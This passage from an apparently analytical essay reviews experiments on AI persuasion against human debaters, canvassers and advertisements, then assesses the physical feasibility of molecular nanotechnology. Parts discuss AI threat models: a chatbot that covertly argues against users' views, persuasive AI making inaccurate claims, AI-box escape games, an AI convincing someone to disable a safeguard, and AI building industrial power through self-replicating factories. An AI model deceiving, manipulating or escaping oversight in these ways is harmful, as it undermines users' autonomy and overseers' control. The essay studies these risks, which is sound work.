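The AI's effect was 13 to 14 points, so its lead over the coached debaters was nearly as large as the debaters' lead over ordinary online workers. Among listeners who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. None of the human persuaders did reliably better than the AI.

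For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims. Their effect on listeners rose by only about one point, which could be chance.

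Limiting the AI's length and speed made much more difference. The debaters had needed about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

This tie is the most informative result about how far persuasion can improve beyond human ability. An unrestricted AI did better than people, so people were below the limit, but its advantage came from how much it could write. When both wrote the same amount at the same pace, there was no sign that the AI argued better than an excellent debater.

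### Donations and petitions

In the fourth experiment, listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and one with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

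That makes the AI more than three times as effective, but the ratio is rough because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with a range of 11.3 to 18.1. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), many of the same researchers asked whether changing someone's opinion and getting them to act are the same skill. AI models talked to British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required a name and an email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

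However, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated across conditions. Of the eight approaches, instructing the AI to give facts about the issue changed opinions most and increased signatures least, though it still raised signing by 16 points. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Getting a sympathiser to sign is useful to a campaign, but it is much easier than getting an opponent to act against their convictions.

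### Larger models, further training and accuracy

Earlier experiments by an overlapping team show what makes one AI more persuasive than another. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues.

Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, about the same size but with different further training, differed by 3.5 points. Further training aimed at persuasion added 2.3 points to freely available models, and a model small enough to run on a laptop then matched the older version of GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points to the leading commercial models.

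An AI told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while instructions to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Giving the AI personal information about the listener added less than half a point, which is surprising given how often people worry about messages tailored to each voter. But the AI received little more than a few demographic facts and the listener's stated opinion, far less than a company might learn from years of someone's private chats.

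The more persuasive versions were usually less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, fact-checking rated only 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points, but that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

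Falsehoods don't seem to have made the AIs more persuasive. One model told to invent information made more false claims than before but was no more persuasive. The false claims more likely appear because an AI trying to produce a lot of facts runs out of good ones. Listeners are poor at noticing false claims. In the experiments with debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the listener felt the persuader had made things up.

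The newer models in the debating experiments reached 13 to 14 points, less than the 15.9 points estimated for the best combination in 2025. The issues and listeners were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the measurements of persuasion show nothing similar to the great increase in AI's mathematical ability over the same period.

### AI against campaign advertisements

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested whether chatbots persuade people better than the advertisements political campaigns already buy. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. They measured the share of people who ended up on the persuader's side, which produces larger numbers than an average rating does.

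A real advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds shifted the views of 13.5% of people on whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, while the chatbots shifted the views of 20.3%. The chatbots shifted the views of 13.6% on a higher minimum wage. A technical fault had replaced the wage advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used a figure from an earlier study, which they adjusted to 5.9%. In both experiments, Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive model overall and xAI's Grok was the least persuasive.

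The earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), had found chatbots about as persuasive as advertisements. The newer chatbots were more capable, but they also wrote more, typically over 600 words per conversation compared with fewer than 300 in the earlier study. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from length. The comparison with advertisements also favours the chatbots because the conversations last several minutes and the videos less than one.

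### More facts, faster

The debaters' study suggests that the AI was more persuasive because it gave people more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI's lead was no longer significant.

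It is less clear why the number of claims would matter. Each claim might add a little persuasive effect. A longer list is also more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about. Or people may take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims.

Some evidence also goes against this explanation. Judging by the reported increase, the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation, yet they tied with a restricted AI that made more than twice as many. Instructing the AI to argue from facts had worked very well in 2025. When Chen and colleagues tested the same instruction, it made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, while those that suggested something the listener could do were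 much more persuasive, though both findings are only correlations. Together with the petition results, the evidence here suggests that information is an important part of the AI's advantage but not all of it.

If the amount of information is the main cause, there may be little room for further gains. In the debaters' study, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each equal gain required multiplying the number of claims by the same factor. Going from 12 claims to 37, roughly a tripling, was associated with a gain of about four points. If that pattern held, another four points would require about 110 claims.

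The unrestricted AI already wrote about 1,900 words in an average conversation, which takes about eight minutes to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. Three times as much text would take 24 minutes to read, but the conversations lasted only about 14. A superintelligence could write all of it instantly, but the person would still have to read it. People may also stop taking in new facts well before they run out of time.

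A superintelligence might instead choose better arguments, so that five claims persuaded people as much as 50. Current experiments can't rule this out, because they show only that today's AI, when held to human length and speed, has not found better arguments than coached debaters have.

### When persuasion costs the listener something

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests, but people can change their opinion on housing policy without giving anything up. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the prediction by using a quiz with money at stake.

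Quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for being right. A persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with them about each question. On some questions the persuader had to argue for the correct answer and on others for the wrong one. Human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% on questions where a human persuader argued for the wrong answer, and to 55.1% where Claude did, a drop about twice as large. In a second experiment, another model, DeepSeek v3, also misled people more often than the human persuaders from the first experiment had, but its overall lead over them was too small to be sure of.

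Claude started about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders at getting people to choose its answer, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question. Much of this decline came from distrust. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. People who had confidently rejected a human persuader's false argument hardly changed their behaviour.

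The quiz takers who chose wrong answers did lose money, but only because they believed the answers were right. Their human persuaders were untrained online workers. The canvassers in the donation experiment were trained, but the most anyone could lose was £1, and many people are glad to give to a children's charity. Nobody has compared AI with trained persuaders at getting people to do something that would seriously harm them, and an ethics committee should not allow such an experiment.

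### Ten months later, and with someone arguing back

In September 2026 the researchers recontacted listeners from the debaters' study, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave.

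Most of the fading seems to happen early. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. A lasting change of about two points is still notable for a single chat of about 15 minutes. Because the effect fades, though, a persuader who needs someone to stay convinced would have to talk to them again, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

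All of these conversations were in writing. A skilled canvasser relies partly on voice, face and manner, and may do better in person, although earlier research found political messages only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. Trust may matter more. The persuaders were strangers, and someone's doctor or oldest friend might well be more persuasive than both the debaters and the AI. The researchers also did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

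None of these experiments gave the listener a second AI to argue the other side. In a real campaign, both sides can use persuasive AI. In a 2007 experiment by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, equally strong arguments from opposing sides tended to cancel out. Arguments from two equally persuasive AIs might cancel out too. This protection would fail if one side had a better AI, or if one company supplied both sides and decided which positions its models would defend.

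### Persuasion outside paid surveys

People in these studies were paid to hold the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some users had a version that secretly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. It did this only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The others had a normal chatbot, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

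Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month changed by about one percentage point after the secret persuasion, which could easily be chance, and by 21 points after the open conversation.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Basic income appeared in about 3.4% of the conversations, and four in ten users never saw a mention of it, even after the researchers had added features to steer people towards economic topics. The mentions were also short, at about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. But rarity doesn't explain everything, because users who had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as others did not change their minds more than those others did.

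The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the secret arguments were weeks old and their effects had had time to fade. Among users whose conversations had offered an opening to raise the subject in the last 24 hours, the effect was about three times the overall figure, though still less than a third of the open conversation's. The secret version also had instructions to be cautious. Even so, its users were more likely to say it seemed biased and less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people but also lose more customers.

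A campaign that wants an open conversation has to find people willing to have one. Chen and colleagues ran a Facebook-style advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to chat with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (fewer than 1%) sent at least two messages. At that rate, reaching half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, on the researchers' assumptions, 57,000 votes.

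They also estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per vote, against $100 for video advertisements. That result depends heavily on their assumption that advertisements lose 99% of their effect outside a survey and chatbots lose none. Most of the experts they asked were less pessimistic about advertisements, and the median guess was that advertisements keep 14% of their effect. If that figure is right, advertisements would cost only about $7 per vote, far less than chatbots.

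McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans have turned to AI for information about elections. Such conversations are a small share of AI use. According to figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. Only about one conversation in 10,000 asked for advice on how to vote.

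Opinions about candidates are also harder to move than opinions about policies. Hause Lin and colleagues had AI models argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in conversations with more than 2,300 Americans. Scientific American reports a shift of a couple of points on a 100-point scale, with larger shifts in similar experiments in Canada and Poland. Some of the effect remained a month later. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this research, puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. An AI conversation therefore has a larger effect than an advertisement here as well, but most people kept their candidate.

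CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that American campaigns are trying out AI text conversations before the 2026 midterms, mainly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had superhuman persuasion, we should see its results by now, and finds no evidence of them.

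The lack of any election visibly swung by chatbots is weak evidence against a small effect, because elections swing by several points for many reasons and nobody would notice one extra point from chatbots. It is much stronger evidence against a very large effect, because if an existing system could convince most people of anything in one conversation, someone would have used it to win an election they were expected to lose badly.

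### Could an AI find weaknesses in the brain?

People who expect a superintelligence to be far more persuasive often compare the brain to software that nobody has checked for security flaws. Optical illusions work on almost everyone, including people who know how they work. Humans never had to evolve defenses against a mind much cleverer than any human, so there could be similar flaws in how people judge arguments or decide whom to trust. On this view, studying champion debaters reveals little about how persuasive a superintelligence could be, because they only use the kinds of argument that people already know.

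The Go program KataGo shows that an excellent average record can hide a fatal blind spot. But its attackers could play against an exact copy of it as often as they liked. A persuader can't reset a person after a failed attempt, and the person may remember it and become suspicious, as the quiz takers did. An AI could avoid this problem if it had an accurate simulation of its target's brain, but nobody knows how to make one.

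An AI could instead learn from millions of conversations with different people. Hackenburg and colleagues tried a small version of this in 2025. They used more than 56,000 conversations to train a model to predict which reply would change a listener's mind most, then had it choose among at least a dozen candidate replies at every turn. For leading models, this added the 0.6 points mentioned above. The search found no sign of a hidden flaw, but it was limited to replies that the AI would have written anyway, and a far larger search might find something new.

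Starting in 2002, Yudkowsky tried to show that a clever enough talker could persuade even a forewarned listener. In text conversations, he played an AI locked in a box, and the other players were determined not to let it out. By his own account, he won three of five games. The result is suggestive because the losers did exactly what they had set out not to do. But five games are very few, the only real stake was a sum of money in some of them, and he has never released the transcripts.

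Sceptics point out that the simplest defence against persuasion is to stop listening, and the experiments leave out nearly everyone who would. People can also delay a decision, ask a friend or consult another AI. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Distrust should work best against manipulation, but only after people notice it, and participants in the experiments were bad at noticing false claims.

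These defences protect people on average, but some dangerous uses of persuasion need to work on only a few people. A fraudster can contact a million people and live off the few who reply. An AI that wanted someone to switch off a safeguard might need to convince only one of the people with access. The risk then depends largely on how persuadable the most susceptible person is, which average effects don't show. Requiring two people to approve the change would help more than making each of them a little harder to persuade.

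A small advantage can also matter if it applies to enough people. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the American presidency, by 537 votes. A chatbot that shifted the votes of a million Floridians by one percentage point would have moved 10,000 votes. Velez and colleagues agree that an effect as small as the one they found could decide a close election. This is a good reason to care about who controls a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but it isn't evidence that AI can become much more persuasive, because a mediocre persuader with that many listeners would have the same power.

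Present AI systems are a long way from being able to convince most people of any viewpoint in one conversation. Even on proposals that the debaters had chosen for being easy to argue, about half of the AI's opponents still did not support the proposal afterwards. Extending current methods seems unlikely to be enough, because larger models have brought only modest gains and reading speed limits how many facts anyone can take in. An unknown weakness in human judgement would change that, but so far it is only a possibility.

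### What remains of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In written conversations about policy, people are not close to the limit of persuasion, contrary to the idea behind the prediction. AI outperformed every group of trained people in the tests by four to six points. For every group except the coached one, that margin was at least half the size of the group's own effect.

The prediction was narrower, and no experiment has tested it exactly. It was about persuading people to act against their own interest, and it compared AI with trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools. The closest evidence goes against it. A conversation with the AI increased the average gift by over three times as much as one with a professional canvasser, and AI misled quiz takers more than ordinary people did. Neither result involves a serious sacrifice, so Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say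 the question is still open.

A persuader who can immediately answer every objection with 300 relevant words has a real advantage in a text conversation, whatever its source. This weakens another reply they could make, that the AI's lead comes from typing speed, just as they attribute its strength at chess to speed.

Their mention of tools is a better defence. The debaters had to type every message from scratch, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to stop them from using AI-written text. They also could not start a reply while the listener was typing. A team of debaters with a searchable file of prepared paragraphs could send nearly as much text as the AI does, without needing AI to write any of it. If the amount of information explains the AI's lead, most of that lead should disappear against such a team. The experiment would be cheap to run, and a clear AI victory would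 refute most of the prediction, except for the part about acts that do people serious harm.

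## Molecular nanotechnology: design studies and physical objections

Nobody has built a molecular factory, so the case for one rests largely on design studies. In the most detailed, *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler described a desktop factory rather than the tiny roaming assemblers he had imagined in his earlier book. He calculated how accurate, fast and strong the factory's parts could be.

### A factory that can copy itself

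In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide. Drexler's tools would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, so that a bond forms only there. The tools would work in a vacuum, to keep stray molecules away. The machinery would be made of diamond or similarly stiff materials, which he calls diamondoid.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe how the factory would work:

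1. Sorting devices take small organic molecules out of a solution and turn them the right way round.
2. Belts and rollers press the molecules together into building blocks up to about a thousandth of a millimetre wide.
3. Robot arms join the blocks into larger parts, and larger arms join those, until the product is finished. The whole process has ten stages.

Drexler estimated that such a factory could make a one-kilogram object in about an hour. The factory would also weigh about a kilogram, so if it could make all its own parts, it could copy itself in about an hour.

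An arm a million times shorter than a factory robot's, moving at the same speed, finishes each stroke in a millionth of the time, and Drexler expected about a million operations a second. But a kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so one arm placing a million atoms a second would need over a trillion years to assemble it, while 10¹⁶ arms would need about 80 minutes. Making that many arms would require machines that copy themselves. If their number doubled every hour, one machine would become more than 10¹⁶ in a little over two days.

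The factory would also need computers. Drexler designed some that calculate with sliding rods, so they too could be made of diamond-like parts. According to figures GiveWell lists, each switch would give off less than 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. That is below Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit at room temperature, so only steps that erase no bits could give off so little.

### Thermal jitter

Everything at room temperature vibrates, and an arm that shakes by more than the width of an atom can't choose where to put one. Drexler's central estimate treats the arm as a spring. Heat gives a spring an average energy of ½kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. A spring of stiffness kₛ stores ½kₛx² when something moves it a distance x. Setting the two equal gives the typical error in position:

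σ = √(kT / kₛ)

At 300 K, the thermal energy kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would then jitter by a σ of about 0.02 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is more than seven times as long, at 0.15 nanometres. An arm with a hundredth of that stiffness would jitter by 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the length of the bond and too much to place individual atoms accurately.

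A factory makes so many placements that rare, large errors matter as well. Suppose a placement fails whenever the tip is more than half a bond length off in one direction. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, that happens about once in 6,500 attempts. The smallest assembler Drexler proposed has about 20 million atoms, according to Freitas and Merkle, so at one placement per atom each copy would contain about 3,000 mistakes. At 23 newtons per metre, the error rate falls to one in 100 million, which Drexler considered good enough for this assembler, and about four copies in five would have no mistakes. At 45 newtons per metre, it falls to one in 10¹⁵. Drexler wanted to use diamond because accuracy increases so steeply with stiffness.

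The estimate is sound, but it covers only positioning errors. A tool in exactly the right place can still cause the wrong reaction.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's most famous critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), he said the nanobots Drexler envisioned would "never" arrive.

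He gave two reasons, summarised in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024). The first is that controlling a reaction means controlling about ten atoms at once, and the "fingers" needed to hold them are too fat to fit into the tiny space where the reaction happens. The second is that the fingers are sticky, so an atom that bonds to one may not come off.

In an exchange of letters published by Baum (2003) in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Drexler replied that his design has no such fingers. A tool carries a small reactive molecule whose atoms hold each other in place, so the tool only has to position the molecule as a whole. Sticking is still a difficulty, but it does not always prevent the method from working, since by 2026 researchers had used positioned tools both to add material and to remove it. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular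 Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* reports that Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham and himself a sceptic, said Smalley had misunderstood key parts of the idea.

Smalley then argued instead that if the tools worked like enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, they would need water and could make little beyond the kinds of material found in living things. Drexler answered that conveyors, rather than water, would bring the molecules together, and that neighbouring atoms on the tool could act as a solvent. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the reactions that work reliably would make "a very, very short list".

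Smalley was wrong about the need for water. Chemists showed in the 1980s that some enzymes work in almost dry solvents, and manufacturers already grow diamond from gas. His objection that only a short list of reactions would work is much stronger, and Drexler had no set of tested reactions to answer it with. But a short list might be enough, since a factory only needs reactions that can make its own parts and something else useful. The letters between the two men did not settle whether such a set exists, and nobody GiveWell interviewed considered them conclusive.

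### Why cells use soft machines

The physicist Richard Jones, then at the University of Sheffield, is a more careful critic. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he finds no obvious errors in Drexler's book and no violations of physical law. He objects that many vital components are "black boxes", with a stated function but no worked-out design, and that Drexler underestimated two features of the nanoscale.

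One physical objection to molecular nanotechnology is Brownian motion, the random jostling of small objects by the molecules around them. Another is the strength of surface forces. A cube 10 nanometres wide has a million times as much surface for its volume as a cube one centimetre wide, so parts that would slide freely at the scale of a car engine may stick together or lose energy as heat at the nanoscale. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (2005), Jones accepts that the jitter in a part's position can be smaller than an atom, but doubts that this is enough. He asks for simulations of whole mechanisms at realistic temperatures, in which both the arm and its mounting shake.

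Cells take advantage of Brownian motion, which delivers molecules to where they are needed. Weak bonds hold proteins in shape, and breaking one takes only a few times kT, so heat alone can separate badly fitted parts, which can then bind again. A carbon–carbon bond takes about 140 times kT to break, so a misplaced carbon atom tends to stay where it is. Jones would rather imitate the cell's methods in synthetic materials than work against the conditions that cells exploit.

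Drexler's machines would run in a vacuum, so no liquid would jostle them, though their own atoms would still vibrate. Freitas and Merkle add that most of the cell's machines don't hold parts at chosen positions, so they never needed to be stiff. Evolution also had to start with molecules that worked in water, and may never have had a path to building with diamond.

Jones also points out that the surface of a very small diamond sphere turns into graphite. *The hard limits of hard nanotech* cites adamantane in response, a cage of ten carbon atoms arranged as in diamond and capped with hydrogen, which can melt at 270 °C and crystallise again undamaged. Some tiny pieces of diamond are evidently stable, but this doesn't show that a gear with thousands of atoms or a tool with a deliberately reactive tip would be.

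Jones's last objection, a practical one, is that diamond's strength matters little in medicine, energy storage or computing, where softer approaches may get results much sooner. That is a good reason for a government to fund something else, but it would matter less to a superintelligence with plenty of research labour.

### Other materials and larger objects

Moriarty doubts that the technique would work for arbitrary materials. In his comments on *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he calls hydrogen-capped diamond one of the few suitable surfaces. Its atoms keep the regular pattern of the crystal beneath them and have no unused bonds. On many other surfaces the atoms rearrange, so a sequence of steps that works on diamond may fail on them.

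Drexler wrote in 1986 that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist", as Freitas and Merkle note. A factory limited to diamond-like carbon could still copy itself if its motors and computers needed no other material. Moriarty's objection is therefore more about what the factory could produce than about whether it is feasible.

He is also sceptical about scaling up to large objects. Even with one error in 10¹⁵ placements, a kilogram of carbon would contain about 50 billion mistakes. If that kilogram were divided into 10¹⁶ small machines, though, there would be about one mistake for every 200,000 machines, and a factory with spares could keep working. Achieving such a low error rate would be harder than tolerating the mistakes that remain.

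In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed molecular nanotechnology for Congress. According to GiveWell, it found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments. The discussion took up only four pages, but I think the verdict was fair, because a calculation with no known errors can still predict a machine's behavior poorly.

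### What living cells prove

The algae that Yudkowsky and Soares cite are the best evidence that tiny self-copying factories are possible. The algae are also programmable, because their ribosomes assemble proteins from coded instructions.

At a 2005 debate in Nottingham, which Moriarty wrote up, one speaker cited ATP synthase, a rotating enzyme about ten nanometres across, and asked whether such machines prove that Drexler's version of nanotechnology is feasible. They don't, because although cells can make glass shells, teeth and wood, no known cell makes diamond gears or operates in a vacuum. The absence of such machinery in nature is only weak evidence against its feasibility, since evolution hasn't produced jet engines either. But the case for it has to come from physics and chemistry, and biological examples add little.

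The supply of energy limits how fast machines could replicate. Averaged over day and night, a sunny place receives about 200 watts per square metre, or 17 million joules a day. Extracting a kilogram of carbon from carbon dioxide takes at least 33 million joules, so a solar-powered machine of any design could gain at most about half a kilogram of carbon per square metre per day. A productive algae pond gains about 12 grams, so machines could do up to roughly 40 times better. But even machines able to double every hour could do so only until they began to shade one another.

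*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* points out that humans are made of the cell's ordinary materials and still build power stations. Even if nothing better than biology is possible at the nanoscale, an AI could use large robots to build more robots. The article cites an estimate that such factories could double in about five weeks. At that rate, one factory would become a million in less than two years. A reader objected that machine shops can already make most of their own parts but still buy electronics and special steels. Replacing those suppliers would slow the doubling, though probably not stop it. An AI could therefore gain enormous industrial power without Drexler's factory, but more slowly.

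### From proteins to diamond

Someone would still have to build the first molecular factory with today's tools. Yudkowsky has long suggested that a superintelligence could begin by designing proteins that fit together into a simple machine and ordering them from commercial laboratories. That machine would build a stiffer one, and so on, until the machines were made of diamond-like parts. Drexler also planned to start with soft machines in liquid. This first step looks more plausible than it once did, because AI can now predict the shapes of most proteins.

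The physicist titotal thinks the main difficulty comes later, when a protein arm has to place atoms. The arm would wobble, holding a tool less steadily than a laboratory microscope does, and the chemical problems would be the same. Titotal compares placing atoms to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then tearing your hand away.

A team that included Freitas and Merkle simulated a tool that lowers a pair of carbon atoms onto a diamond surface. The pair bonded to the surface as planned. But withdrawing the tool without the pair took more energy than pulling the pair back off the surface, and in four out of five simulated attempts the pair came away with the tool. The calculations also suggested that two such tools would fuse if their tips met.

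titotal guesses that, at the current rate of research, factories of this kind are at least 60 years away, if they can work at all. That estimate deliberately excludes an intelligence explosion, so it is of little use for predicting how long a superintelligence would need. The chemical difficulties would be the same for any designer, but a superintelligence might find a tool that avoids them. In a later, more detailed simulation, a similar tool left the carbon pair behind every time. titotal doubts that result, and without an experiment it is hard to know which simulation to believe.

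### The cost of simulating a reaction

Solving the equations of quantum mechanics would settle such disputes, but it takes a great deal of computation. Every electron affects every other, so the computing time for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations. The computing time for coupled cluster, a standard accurate method, grows as the seventh power of the size of the system, so doubling the system multiplies the time by 2⁷, or 128. Density functional theory is faster but less accurate. Its computing time typically grows as the third power, so doubling the system multiplies the time by eight.

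Suppose, to compare how they grow, that either method takes an hour for ten atoms.

| Atoms | Third power | Seventh power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 20 | 8 hours | 5 days |
| 40 | 2.7 days | 1.9 years |
| 80 | 3 weeks | 240 years |

A million times as much computing power would let the accurate method handle a system only about seven times as large.

The method that needs less computation often misestimates a reaction's energy barrier by 0.1 electronvolts or more. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts changes the predicted reaction rate about 50-fold, and an error of 0.2 changes it more than 2,000-fold.

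A designer can allow for simulation errors by leaving a margin. If a tool is to cause the wrong reaction only once in 100 million attempts, the barrier to the wrong reaction has to be about 0.5 electronvolts higher than the barrier to the right one. If a simulation predicts a difference of 1 electronvolt, an error of 0.2 electronvolts still leaves the difference above 0.5. An AI could search through millions of tools for those with large margins, provided it knew roughly how large the errors could be.

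Some methods avoid the seventh-power scaling by exploiting the fact that electrons far apart hardly affect each other. In 2013 the chemist Frank Neese and colleagues used one to run a coupled-cluster calculation on a whole protein with 644 atoms. Designers also wouldn't need to simulate an entire factory this accurately. The reaction at the tip of a tool might involve a hundred atoms, the stiff parts behind it behave much like springs, and the factory would repeat the same few reactions.

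These shortcuts are least reliable when bonds are half broken, as they are in the middle of a reaction. Following a reaction over time also takes many calculations. A typical step covers a femtosecond, so simulating one nanosecond takes a million steps.

AI models can learn from calculations that take a lot of computing and then predict energies far faster, but they tend to repeat the errors of the calculations that trained them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from more than 100,000 structures that people had measured in laboratories. Nobody has a comparable collection for diamond tools, but the equations are known, so an AI could produce its own examples by running very accurate calculations on small groups of atoms. The seventh-power scaling is therefore a property of one family of methods, and a superintelligence might well find better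 ones, though it would still need a way to check them on unfamiliar structures.

### Possible, but not on the first attempt

A machine can be physically possible even if nobody could design it correctly without experiments. Some of the information a designer needs is specific to individual objects, such as the uncontrolled arrangement of atoms at the end of a real microscope tip, or the defects and stray molecules on a real surface. Even a perfect simulation gives the wrong answer if it starts from the wrong arrangement.

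Suppose the route from proteins to a diamond factory has 20 steps, and a superintelligence has a 90% chance of designing each one correctly without experiments. The chance that all 20 work the first time is only 12%. If it could instead test three independent designs at each step, the chance that at least one works would be 99.9% per step and 98% for the whole route. With a month for each round of tests, all 60 tests would take 20 months.

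But the three designs may all rely on the same mistaken assumption about how a diamond surface behaves. If so, they will all fail, and the AI will have to find out why before it can try again.

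## Molecular nanotechnology: laboratory results and the distance to manufacture

In May 2026, CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company owned by the Canadian Bank Note Company, reported that it had placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen spots on a silicon surface by bringing two solids together and pulling them apart. This is mechanosynthesis, which forms chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. Drexler's proposed factory depends on it. Freitas and Merkle, who have argued for such factories for decades, are among the report's authors.

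### How the carbon gets onto the silicon

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures a small electric current between them, which rises steeply as the gap narrows. It can show single atoms, and since 1989 researchers have used it to move them. But they seldom know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, and the arrangement can change during an experiment.

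Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, got round this by swapping the tip and the sample. The moving part is a silicon chip with a flat, clean top tens of nanometres across. It passes over a silicon surface dotted with tall molecules. When the chip is above one of these molecules, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and images the chip.

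Construction takes place on the chip, and the same molecules serve as tools. Each has three legs that bond to the surface and a rigid cage of atoms with a structure like adamantane's. A pair of carbon atoms points upwards from a germanium atom in the cage, and an iodine atom caps the pair so that it doesn't react too early.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this instrument in a vacuum at 4 K, or −269 °C. They placed each carbon pair in six steps:

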